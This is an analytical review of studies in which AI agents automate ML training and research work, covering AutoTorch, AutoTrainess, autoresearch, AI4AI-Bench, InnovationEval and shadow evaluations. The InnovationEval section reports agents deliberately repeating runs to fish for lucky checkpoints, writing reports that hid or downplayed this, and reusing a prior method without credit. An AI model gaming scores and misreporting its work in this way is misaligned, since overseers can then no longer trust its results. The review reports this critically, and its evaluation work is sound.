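LinkedIn has built checks of this kind into the repair loop of AutoTorch, a system it has used since May 2026. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which coding agents write PyTorch models and their training code. Much of the work is replacing models written in TensorFlow, another machine learning library, or XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees.

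The agent first works on one GPU with a sample of the data. AutoTorch runs the generated code against LinkedIn's training platform to check that they work together. It then trains the model for 30 steps and checks that the loss falls, the gradients are finite and the outputs are not all nearly the same. It also flags a suspiciously low starting loss. When a check fails, the agent gets the scores and the evidence, patches the code and tries again.

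For a TensorFlow model, AutoTorch can also compare the new model with the old one on the same inputs. It combines five scores from 0 to 100:

S = 0.35 · outputs + 0.20 · task metric + 0.15 · trainability + 0.15 · code style + 0.15 · structure

A close match needs at least 90 points and has to pass the platform and training checks. If the outputs score 70 and everything else is perfect, the total is 89.5, which is just too low. The comparison can reveal faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. In one case, the agent had to fix mismatches in the data and the evaluation before the new model matched the old one. In another, it repaired the preprocessing and the handling of gradients in a model with 200 million embedding parameters.

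The median job took four rounds and 6.3 hours, and one in ten took 32 hours or more. Setup and the first scored version took a median of 2.5 hours, while each later repair took 46 minutes. If a fresh start took as long as that first version, c would be about 0.3. With p = 0.3, a repair would then be worthwhile if it had at least a 10% chance of success. A fresh start could probably reuse some of the setup, which would raise the required chance somewhat.

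An engineer reviews the code before the agent starts full training on several GPUs. A converted model with fewer than 90 points needs an engineer's explicit approval to proceed. This order keeps most failed repairs on a single GPU. The 30-step test will still miss some faults. Ding and Zhan's check for wrong training labels typically needed 250 steps to detect the problem. The test's sampled data may also leave out an unusually long example that later exhausts the GPU's memory.

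Of 115 runs, 92 produced a fully trained model, and 77 of those (67% of all runs) met LinkedIn's quality requirements. Engineering teams estimate the elapsed time for a migration at about two weeks now, compared with eight weeks by hand.

A second system, AutoResearch, starts from a model that already trains correctly and looks for improvements. It typically runs four experiments at a time and compares them all with the current best model. It tests the final choice on data not used in the search, to guard against lucky scores. The chosen model beat the original on that data in 28 of 100 production pipelines.

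Brand-new models and replacements for XGBoost models are harder to check because they have no older network whose outputs they should reproduce. Before full training, AutoTorch can test only whether the code runs, trains on the sample and exports properly. Engineers can't tell whether the model is good enough until the expensive full run has finished. They are still responsible for reviews and model-specific fixes, and the fixes take about two days of work when needed. Ray and colleagues don't report how often engineers overrode the automatic checks, so readers can't tell from the success rates how well the agents would do without engineers.

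## Does the same agent do better with scripts or with freedom to write code?

The fairest test is to give one model the same task twice, once with ready-made parts and once with the freedom to write its own. Two sets of experiments from 2026 come close to this, and their results seem to disagree. Agents that post-trained language models scored higher when people had fixed part of the work in advance, while a model improving an existing training program did better when it could rewrite the code.

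### AutoTrainess: a fixed way to train

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues tested AutoTrainess on PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to train a base model for one test. Their baseline agent has only a command line and writes its own training code. The AutoTrainess agent has the same command line plus four interfaces, which are mostly written instructions with a few scripts.

| Interface | What people fixed | What the agent still does |
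|---|---|---|
| Data | Three stages (choose sources, build the dataset, check it) and the right to train only after the check | Finds data, and writes the code that cleans, rewrites or generates examples |
| Training | LlamaFactory, an open-source fine-tuning program, with scripts to install and launch it | Sets the hyperparameters and the chat template, and defines the reward for reinforcement learning |
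| Evaluation | The benchmark's own test program, a minimum number of questions, and a summary of 15 random answers | Works out whether the data, the training or the prompt format is to blame for the wrong answers |
| Planning and logging | The form of a plan before each round and a log entry after it | Decides what to try next and what would count as success |

The training interface is the strictest. The agent may not write its own training loop or switch to another framework, even when LlamaFactory crashes. For supervised fine-tuning, it must train all the weights and start with a small trial run. In the arithmetic example, this agent could write a program to generate extra problems with long sums, but the ban on custom loops would probably prevent it from using the carry loss.

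The agent still controlled most of what raised scores. The model improved in 8 of the 26 rounds in which the agent chose data resembling the test, and in 7 of the 31 in which it changed the chat template. It improved in only 1 of the 35 rounds that used a more elaborate method, training on pairs of better and worse answers.

### How large the gain was

All three combinations of model and scaffold scored higher with the interfaces.

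| Model and scaffold | Command line only | AutoTrainess | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 23.21 | 26.94 | 3.73 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 | 3.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 | 7.45 |

The gains did not extend to every base model. On Gemma-3-4B, GPT-5.4 lost 1.0 point in Codex CLI and 1.1 in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 13.6.

The first gain in the table could easily be luck. Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs, but Rank and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 three times in Codex CLI without any interfaces, and its overall score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of

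√2 × 2.4 = 3.4

so if the interfaces did nothing, a gain of 3.73 or more would still turn up about 14% of the time. Rank and colleagues' average for this model and scaffold was 20.2, three points below Yu and colleagues' baseline. The two groups used different GPUs and perhaps different reasoning settings, and small changes like these may matter nearly as much as the interfaces.

The three comparisons are stronger evidence when taken together. The average gain is 4.9 points, about 2.5 standard errors if the noise is similar in each. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although nobody has measured the noise for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

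The individual results suggest that the interfaces helped mainly by preventing runs that achieved nothing. On function calling, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode scored 98% and 97% with two of the base models and zero with the other two. With AutoTrainess, it scored at least 90% with all four. That improvement accounts for about 3.3 of the 3.6 points it gained. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows a similar pattern. Excluding AIME, where the base models score almost nothing, 8 of its 24 command-line results exactly matched the untouched base model's, compared with 4 when it used AutoTrainess.

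The two setups also differ in more than the agent's freedom to write training code. AutoTrainess comes with advice about data and evaluation, and its instructions forbid the agent to stop until it reaches an explicit target. PostTrainBench sets no such target, so the agent is supposed to continue until its time runs out. Agents in PostTrainBench often quit with hours left, so some of the gain may come from making them keep working.

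### Removing one interface at a time

Yu and colleagues also removed each interface in turn, using GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI on Qwen3-4B. The last column gives the number of times the agent sent a trained model to evaluation.

| Interfaces | Score | Failed training commands | Failed evaluation commands | Models sent to evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32.6 | 7.2% | 7.6% | 111 |
| No data interface | 29.1 | 12.7% | 7.0% | 95 |
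| No evaluation interface | 24.0 | 6.6% | 22.8% | 70 |
| No planning or logging | 24.1 | 3.2% | 19.6% | 30 |
| No training interface | 20.2 | 6.7% | 12.0% | 58 |
| None | 26.7 | not reported | not reported | 86 |

Evaluation commands failed three times as often without the evaluation interface. An agent that assembles these commands itself has to start the right model server, point it at the right checkpoint and put the output in the right folder. Without the log, the agent could still run the evaluation program, but it lost track of which server was running and which fixes had already worked.

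The interface also changed how the agent used a successful evaluation. In one run on HealthBench, the agent with the interface studied the model's wrong answers and generated new examples in areas where the model was weak, such as travel advice. The agent without the interface kept mostly the same data and tried other random seeds and training settings.

Removing only the training interface gave the lowest score in the table, 6.5 points below having no interfaces. Training commands failed no more often than before, but the agent saved its models less consistently, and evaluation commands failed more. This is possibly because the other three interfaces are designed to work with the missing one. They require the agent to evaluate a model in a standard place and format, and it now has to write its own code to do that. An agent with no interfaces can organise the whole job in its own way.

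Chance is just as plausible an explanation. A score on one base model averages 7 results instead of 28, so its standard deviation should be about twice that of an overall score, or nearly 5 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, more than the 6.5-point gap. Even the drop from 32.6 to 20.2 is less than two standard deviations. The failure rates are probably better evidence than the scores, since they are based on many commands per run.

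Two other studies also keep the agent the same and remove ready-made parts. *TSFLab* (2026) describes a workbench for agents that reproduce forecasting research. When its developers removed the program that runs experiments, agents wrote their own training and evaluation code and began making evaluation mistakes. Some tuned their models on the test scores, and some averaged the errors of each batch, which gives the wrong result when batches differ in size. Removing the written guide did even more harm, and every rejected attempt then split a standard dataset at the wrong points. With the complete workbench, a lightweight agent finished as many tasks as stronger ones.

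*PithTrain* (2026), which describes a compact system for training large models, measures an agent's effort rather than its success. Giving the agent written playbooks with helper scripts cut the number of turns it needed by 70% on one recurring task and 52% on another. GPU time hardly changed, because the agent had to launch the same training runs with or without them.

### Autoresearch: one file and five minutes

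The agents in PostTrainBench have to build a pipeline before they can improve anything. The autoresearch agent starts with one that works. Andrej Karpathy released this small project in March 2026 (LinkedIn's AutoResearch is a separate system). Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the work among three files. A person writes instructions in `program.md`. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. Neither of them touches `prepare.py`, which loads the data and measures the result. The agent then repeats four steps:

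1. Change something in `train.py`.
2. Train a small language model for exactly five minutes.
3. Read the score on text held back from training.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better. If the held-back text has T tokens and B bytes, and L is the average loss per token, then

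bits per byte = (L · T) / (B · ln 2)

A model with a loss of 3.0 on tokens that average 4.4 bytes scores about 0.98. Loss per token would be misleading if the agent changed the vocabulary, because longer tokens are harder to predict but there are fewer of them. Measuring loss per byte avoids this problem.

The time limit makes very different designs comparable, such as a small model and a larger one that completes fewer training steps in that time. Karpathy acknowledges that the result holds only for the GPU used.

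*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent made these changes on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on a 24-layer one. They cut the time the larger model needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The test on a second model matters because a single five-minute run is a noisy measure of whether a change helps. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate from a similar benchmark that checking each change with a single run would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements. Some of the 20 changes may therefore do nothing. But the changes also made a larger model train faster, which lucky scores alone would not have done, so at least some of them must be real improvements.

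The 11% figure doesn't show that the agent needed to write code, because nobody had run a conventional search on the same task. Critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, which has run similar loops for years. He replied that the older methods he had in mind were far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet.

### Fourteen settings against the whole file

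Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison later the same month in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each on the autoresearch task and repeated every method three times. Some methods could change only 14 settings, within ranges the researchers set. A program had collected these settings from the constants in `train.py`, and they included the model's depth, the batch sizes and several learning rates. Other methods could rewrite the whole file. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, both ways.

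The main classical method was TPE, a common choice in AutoML. It sorts past trials into a good group and the rest, estimates how often settings λ occur in each group, and next tries settings for which

p(λ | good) / p(λ | rest)

is high. It knows nothing about language models. In the table, the last column gives the share of trials that crashed because the GPU ran out of memory.

| Method | What it may change | Best score (± standard deviation) | Out of memory |
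|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting program) | – | about 0.991 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | The whole file | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole file | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Hybrid with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
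| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

Qwen3.5-27B did better with freedom. It improved on the starting program by about 0.01 with the whole file, but hardly at all with the menu.

Poor searching, rather than the menu itself, held Qwen3.5-27B back. TPE used the same 14 settings and did better than Qwen3.5-27B did when it could edit the whole file. Even random choice beat Qwen3.5-27B on the menu, although more than half of the random trials crashed. Qwen3.5-27B stayed too close to its starting point, moving about a seventh as far as TPE from one trial to the next. Editing code let it apply knowledge of how language models are built instead of relying on a numerical search.

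Freedom to edit code helped only the models that were capable enough to use it. A version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights made no real progress by editing code, finishing at 0.9910. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced a failing program in 87–94% of its trials, mostly because of ordinary runtime errors. When it could only choose from the menu, and so couldn't break the program, it performed about as well as the 0.8-billion-weight Qwen.

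Claude Opus 4.6 and TPE effectively tied, because the gap between them was about a tenth of the spread between repeated runs. Ferreira and colleagues did not report results for Claude Opus 4.6 choosing only from the menu, so the menu and the freedom to write code can be compared directly only for weaker models.

Their code editor was also less capable than the agents Karpathy had in mind. In each trial, the model received the best version of `train.py` and the results so far, and returned a complete new file. It could not test a change before submitting it or look up documentation. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) contrasts chat interfaces like this with coding environments, where the model can explore files, run code and debug it before submitting a result. A full coding agent might well have done better than 0.9770.

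### The hybrid

The best score came from combining a language model with a classical optimiser. Ferreira and colleagues call their hybrid Centaur. Its classical half, CMA-ES, draws each new set of settings from a normal distribution,

λ ~ N(m, σ²C)

where m is its current best guess, σ is how far it looks from that guess, and C records which settings it should change together. After each trial it shifts the distribution towards whatever worked. On about 30% of trials, the language model sees m, σ, C, the five best results and the last 20 trials, and may replace the proposal. CMA-ES learns from the result either way.

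In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and attention over the full text in every layer. Qwen3.5-27B replaced these with a batch size of 64, which suits GPU hardware better, and short-range attention, which saves memory. It also raised one learning rate. The resulting score was the best of that run so far. CMA-ES handles attention patterns only as labels, so it could have found that short-range attention worked only by trying it.

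The language model helps most when it makes a minority of the proposals. When Qwen3.5-27B made 30% of them, the hybrid scored 0.9763 (lower is better), compared with 0.9785 for CMA-ES alone. The hybrid's results also varied less across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 compared with 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone. When the model made 80% of the proposals, the hybrid's score worsened to 0.9902, much worse than that of CMA-ES alone.

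Centaur's classical half could work only with a prewritten menu, so its success doesn't show that menus are better than free coding. Ferreira and colleagues suggest pairing CMA-ES with an agent that edits code. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a similar system. A language model chooses which features of `train.py` to vary, and a statistical model uses past trials to predict which version to run next. When progress stalls, the language model can add new features to the list.

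On one H100, with the same coding model and the same five-minute runs, the plain autoresearch loop lowered the score from 1.0069 to about 0.9767 and then stopped improving. The combined system reached 0.934. When the researchers stopped the language model from adding features, the search levelled off at a worse score. The largest single gain came from giving the network a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, a change that none of Ferreira and colleagues' 14 settings allowed. Part of the advantage may come from searching for longer, since a longer search by a language model alone reached about 0.956 after 875 experiments. The two studies started from different scores, so their results are not directly comparable.

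Help with choosing experiments improves an agent's results even when its freedom stays the same. *Rehearse* (2026) compares versions of the loop that share one model, each given 100 half-hour experiments and five repeats. The plain loop improved its score by 7.1%. Proposing several ideas and running the first did about as well, at 6.9%. Predicting which idea would work best raised the improvement to 8.4%, and a memory of earlier results raised it to 10.7%.

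### Why the experiments point different ways

The most likely explanation is that the agents start from different points, but this is inferred from separate studies, and no experiment has tested it. An agent in PostTrainBench begins with no pipeline and may finish with no usable model. In autoresearch, the program already works, and a bad edit wastes at most five minutes before the agent returns to the last good version.

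Suppose a run fails with probability f and then scores b, the base model's score, while a successful run scores g. The average score is

f · b + (1 − f) · g

Suppose a failed run scores b = 5. An agent that writes all its own code fails 30% of the time and scores 30 when it succeeds, so it averages 22.5. Scripts cut the failure rate to 5% but limit a successful run to 26, which gives a higher average of 25.0. If both agents start with a working program and can undo mistakes, the failure rate f is close to zero, and the agent that writes its own code averages about 30, compared with about 26 for the agent using scripts.

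Several of the results fit this account. AutoTrainess helped most where command-line runs had ended at the base score, and it helped the weaker model about twice as much as GPT-5.4. If that pattern holds, scripts should matter less as agents improve. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.9 on SmolLM3-3B in plain Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 had scored 25.6 on the same model with all of AutoTrainess's interfaces. But Kimi K3, another recent model, still failed completely on function calling with Qwen3-4B, scoring zero.

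Another explanation that fits almost as well is that the results depend mainly on whether the scripts cover the agent's weak points or its strong ones, and less on the starting point. AutoTrainess handles the training loop and leaves the agent to find data and study errors, which language models do fairly well. Ferreira and colleagues' menu lets the agent set only 14 numbers, and searching over numbers is what Qwen3.5-27B did worst.

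One experiment could test the first explanation. Take one model and one target, such as Qwen3-4B on school arithmetic, and vary two things separately:

| | The agent may only configure a fixed training program | The agent may write or change any training code |
|---|---|---|
| **Empty folder** | It gets a launcher for the program, but no data or settings | It builds everything itself |
| **Working pipeline** | It gets the same launcher with data and settings that already work | It may edit the pipeline in any way |

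All four groups would need the same written advice, time limit and rule about stopping early, and enough runs each to average out the noise. If the starting point is what matters, the fixed program should do better in the top row and free editing should do better in the bottom row. If the fixed program does better in both rows by about the same margin, the explanation is wrong.

Testing the rival explanation requires a different comparison, in which every agent starts from the working pipeline. One group could change only the hyperparameters, another only the data, and a third anything. If the data group does about as well as the group with full freedom, while the hyperparameter group lags far behind as Qwen3.5-27B did, then what is held fixed matters more than how much is.

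## Do agents change how a model learns, or only how the run is set up?

An agent that may rewrite a whole training program can still leave the learning method as it was. In the arithmetic example, it could open `train.py` and make either of these changes:

```python
epochs = 5                                # before: 3
loss   = text_loss + lam * carry_loss     # before: text_loss
```

The first makes the run longer, while the second changes what the model learns from. Both are one-line edits, so their size doesn't show which kind an agent made, and neither does the final score. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore classified the agents' code changes as well as scoring the results. More than half of the submissions changed only the run.

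### Ten repositories and a clean rerun

Each of the benchmark's ten tasks starts with a snapshot of a research code repository that contains a working algorithm and a model to apply it to. The agent has four hours on one B300, a recent data-centre GPU, to improve the algorithm. It can change any of the code, launch its own training runs and check the results on a quick test any number of times.

When the four hours end, the researchers discard any weights the agent trained and run its code from the beginning for up to 12 hours. An evaluator that the agent could never access then scores the last three checkpoints and keeps the best result. The original code goes through the same procedure on the same hardware, so any difference in score comes from the agent's changes or from chance.

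The agent can't complete a full-length run in its four hours, so it has to judge from short trials how a much longer run will go. The quick test is only a rough guide, and on one task it uses a different set of mathematics problems from the final test.

### Converting a result to the common scale

The ten tasks have different metrics, such as the share of puzzles solved or the perplexity on held-back text, so Chi and colleagues convert them all to one scale. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best value the metric allows scores 1.0. For a result x that beats the original,

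score = 0.1 + 0.9 · (x − original) / (optimum − original)

In one task, the agent improves code that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The metric is the share of prompts on which the trained model follows every instruction. The original code reaches 0.424, and Claude Opus 5 raised that to 0.622, so its score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.622 − 0.424) / (1 − 0.424) = 0.409

This means it closed 34% of the distance to a perfect result. Results worse than the original get a score between 0 and 0.1, and a submission that produces no usable model scores 0. For perplexity, the formula uses its logarithm, which is the loss.

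The top of the scale often can't be reached. For example, a perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty, which no model can do. A low score therefore doesn't show how much improvement the agents missed. No human researchers attempted the tasks under the same limits, so the scale also can't show whether the agents did better or worse than people would have.

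### What the agents achieved

The benchmark covers six models, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it acts. Each of the resulting 29 configurations attempted every task once. The table shows the best result on each task.

| What the code does | Original code | Best submission | Score of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model on coding problems | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.111 |
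| Trains a model to solve box-pushing puzzles by reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Trains a small model on a teacher model's judgements of its answers | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.121 |
| Trains a model to judge which of two answers is better | 74.9 | 77.1 | 0.179 |
| Trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.409 |
| Trains an image generator by reinforcement learning | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.714 |
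| Makes a model forget chosen facts | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.207 |
| Trains a generator of molecules (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.129 |
| Averages the weights of 72 image models | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.143 |
| Removes 70% of a language model's weights (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.420 |

The 290 attempts scored 0.166 on average, which means they closed about 7% of the distance to the optimum. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250, or about 17% of the distance. 124 attempts made the code worse, scoring below the 0.1 that unchanged code would have received.

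Much of the average score comes from two tasks, the box-pushing puzzles and weight removal, which averaged 0.34 and 0.33. The other eight tasks averaged about 0.12. Agents made almost no progress on supervised fine-tuning, the method most familiar to them. Only two of the 29 configurations clearly beat the original script, one by a tenth of a percentage point.

On the puzzles, the agents succeeded by replacing the learning method. The original code uses GRPO, which gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt at a puzzle fails, because all the attempts earn the same reward. The submissions with perfect scores instead generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves. One also let the model play and supplied the correct move in each position it reached. Imitation learning is an old idea, but nothing in the task suggested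 it, so the agents had to recognise that it suited the puzzles better.

### How many submissions changed the learning

To classify the submissions, Chi and colleagues had a separate language model read each code change. It looked for four kinds of change to the run:

- how long training lasts and how often it saves
- hyperparameters, such as the learning rate
- which checkpoint to keep
- how many weights to train, and where in the model

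The other four kinds are changes to the loss, the source of supervision, the update rule and the training data, all of which affect how the model learns. Counting new data as a change in learning is generous, because the loss and the update rule can stay the same. But only 21 submissions changed the data, so this choice makes little difference here.

The language model could classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 253 changed how long training lasts or how often it saves. In total, 141 submissions altered only the run, and the other 122 altered the learning, most often through the loss (87) or a new source of supervision (66). The submissions that altered the learning averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for those that altered only the run. The gap of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

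### Why the gap doesn't prove cause

The agents decided for themselves what to change, and the models that changed the learning more often were stronger to begin with. That alone could produce a large gap. Suppose a strong model scores 0.25 whatever it changes and alters the learning in 80% of its submissions. A weak model always scores 0.10 and alters the learning in 20%. If both submit equally often, the submissions that altered the learning average

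0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.22

and the rest average

0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.13

The gap is 0.09, nearly as large as the real one, although changing the learning had no effect on either model.

Differences between models can't explain the whole gap, because it runs in the same direction within four of the five models that Chi and colleagues compared. The tasks also matter. Leaving out the box-pushing puzzles cuts the gap almost in half, with averages of 0.182 and 0.128. Agents also discard changes that test badly. If an agent tries a new loss, sees the quick test get worse and undoes the change, its submission counts as altering only the run. The changes to learning that remain in submissions are mostly ones that had already looked promising.

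Reasoning effort raises the same problem. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that effort helps mainly by making agents more willing to try such changes. However, agents also tested more at higher effort, with OpenAI's models going from a median of 4 evaluations per task to 16. They also finished more reliably, since 12 of the 19 attempts that scored zero were at the two lowest settings. Either difference could raise scores even if agents were no more willing to change how the model learns.

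A single result can also distort these averages. Claude Opus 5 seemed to get worse with more effort, as its average fell from 0.288 at the medium setting to 0.225 at the highest. The whole drop comes from the puzzles, where it scored 1.000 at medium effort and 0.169 at the highest. On the other nine tasks, it did slightly better at the highest setting.

An experiment could settle the question by barring a randomly chosen half of the agents from changing the learning method and comparing their scores with those of the other half.

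### Tracing an absurd score

In the pruning task, the agent must set about 70% of a language model's weights to zero while doing as little damage as possible. The original code identifies the weights that matter least and removes them in a single pass, which leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4.

One agent's first attempt at pruning had a perplexity of 572, more than ten times worse than the original. The program had finished without an error, so the poor score was the only sign of a fault. The agent looked for a bug rather than concluding that its pruning idea was bad, and traced the problem to the activations that pass from layer to layer.

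The new method had two steps. The first passed some sample text through the network to decide how many weights each layer should keep. The second went back to the first layer and used its input to choose which weights to remove. In outline, the first step did this:

```python
x = saved_input
for layer in layers:
    x[:] = layer(x)     # writes the result over saved_input
```

In Python, `x[:] =` changes the existing array, while `x =` would have created a new one. By the end of the loop, `saved_input` therefore held the activations of layer 31, the last layer, instead of the input to layer 0. The second step then used those activations to choose weights in the first layer.

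After fixing this, the agent built a three-stage method. It used a different rule to choose which weights to prune and to adjust the remaining ones, trained each layer to reproduce the original layer's output, and then fine-tuned the whole pruned model to imitate the original. The method added 666 training steps to a task that originally had none, and perplexity fell to just over 13.

The original score made this silent error fixable because the agent knew roughly what a sensible result looked like. If the same kind of error had given a perplexity of 60, the agent might well have blamed the idea and dropped it.

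The best work on weight averaging also began with measurement. The original code gives all 72 models equal weight. One agent first rebuilt the quick test, cutting its run time from about 190 seconds to 0.38, then compared five ways of combining the models. The best added models one at a time and reached 70.25% on the agent's own test, compared with 68.8% for the equal average. Learning the proportions by gradient descent did about as well, at 70.20%. Chi and colleagues say such careful groundwork was the exception among the submissions.

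### InnovationEval: matching a new human method

An agent in AI4AI-Bench may borrow any published method. InnovationEval, from October 2026, asks for a method that is new to the agent. Owen gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither had internet access. The comparison was with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced it. The measure is the share of SDPO's gain that the agent achieved:

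share = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from luck across repeated, nearly identical runs. Comparing at similar training times and excluding the lucky gains left 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

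The agents' reports made the results look better than they were. Both agents had recognised that repeating runs would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 called its repeats "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described the agents' mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect. They barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms. A lab that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would take up much of the time saved.

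Newer models that had probably read about SDPO during training also fell short of its published result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging where it came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the published result when Owen gave it the paper's text. So besides coming up with the idea, an agent has to get a complicated method working and tell whether a bad early result comes from a flawed idea or a bug in the code.

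SDPO is a demanding comparison because it is a success that people chose to publish, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably achieve much less. InnovationEval shows that these agents could not match one good human result, but not how they compare with a typical researcher given the same 3,000 GPU-hours. It has used only one human method so far.

### Shadow evaluations: research without a score

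InnovationEval still gives the agent a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives it a research question instead. Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for each paper's main question, gave it to an agent, and had the same researchers grade the paper the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

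One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a shift in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus money for GPUs.

The agents could do the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. The only technical obstacle people had to remove was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

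The graders still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They had found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents discarded those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals that failed to detect the shift, then argued that no such signal could work.

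AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts, often for the same reasons that the human graders later gave. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. Some collaborators blame a lack of creativity, and others blame an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent did better in finding a real dataset to test on, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses. It too failed to run adequate experiments or contribute anything new, so the failures are not due to OpenClaw alone.

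Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The organisers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway progress. The organisers also could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have lowered its result in InnovationEval.

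Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents reported their disappointing results honestly. When the data didn't support a claim, they dropped it, even if it would have made the paper more appealing. This may be because they had no single score to raise, although the models and instructions also differed.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better in a study from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents wrote programs to train unwanted behaviours out of small open models. The ten behaviours included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours, and they could read the literature and one another's results. Each program trained the model for about half an hour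 on one GPU.

The score on each test is the share of the distance from the untreated model to a perfect result. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests:

score = (c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes half the distance on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average is 0.33 but its geometric mean is zero. So an agent can't succeed by raising the score on one test and neglecting the others. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

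For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a training method. Together they proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

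This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. The human researchers could not test or revise their proposals, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Even if human and agent ideas had the same distribution of quality, with about four human proposals per behaviour, an agent method would come first about 97% of the time, and agents would win on all seven behaviours about 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues also say the comparison is not direct.

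The study does show the value of cheap testing. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most about $960, plus GPU time. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, although all the agents had access to the published literature.

The agents wrote programs that changed how the model learned, but mostly by choosing and adjusting published techniques. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, that 98% of the methods against flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following earlier work. Of the methods against power-seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. When a language model judge accepted only novel proposals, the agents produced more original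 methods that scored at least as well on the original tests. In simulated conversations, results improved greatly on power-seeking but worsened on flattery.

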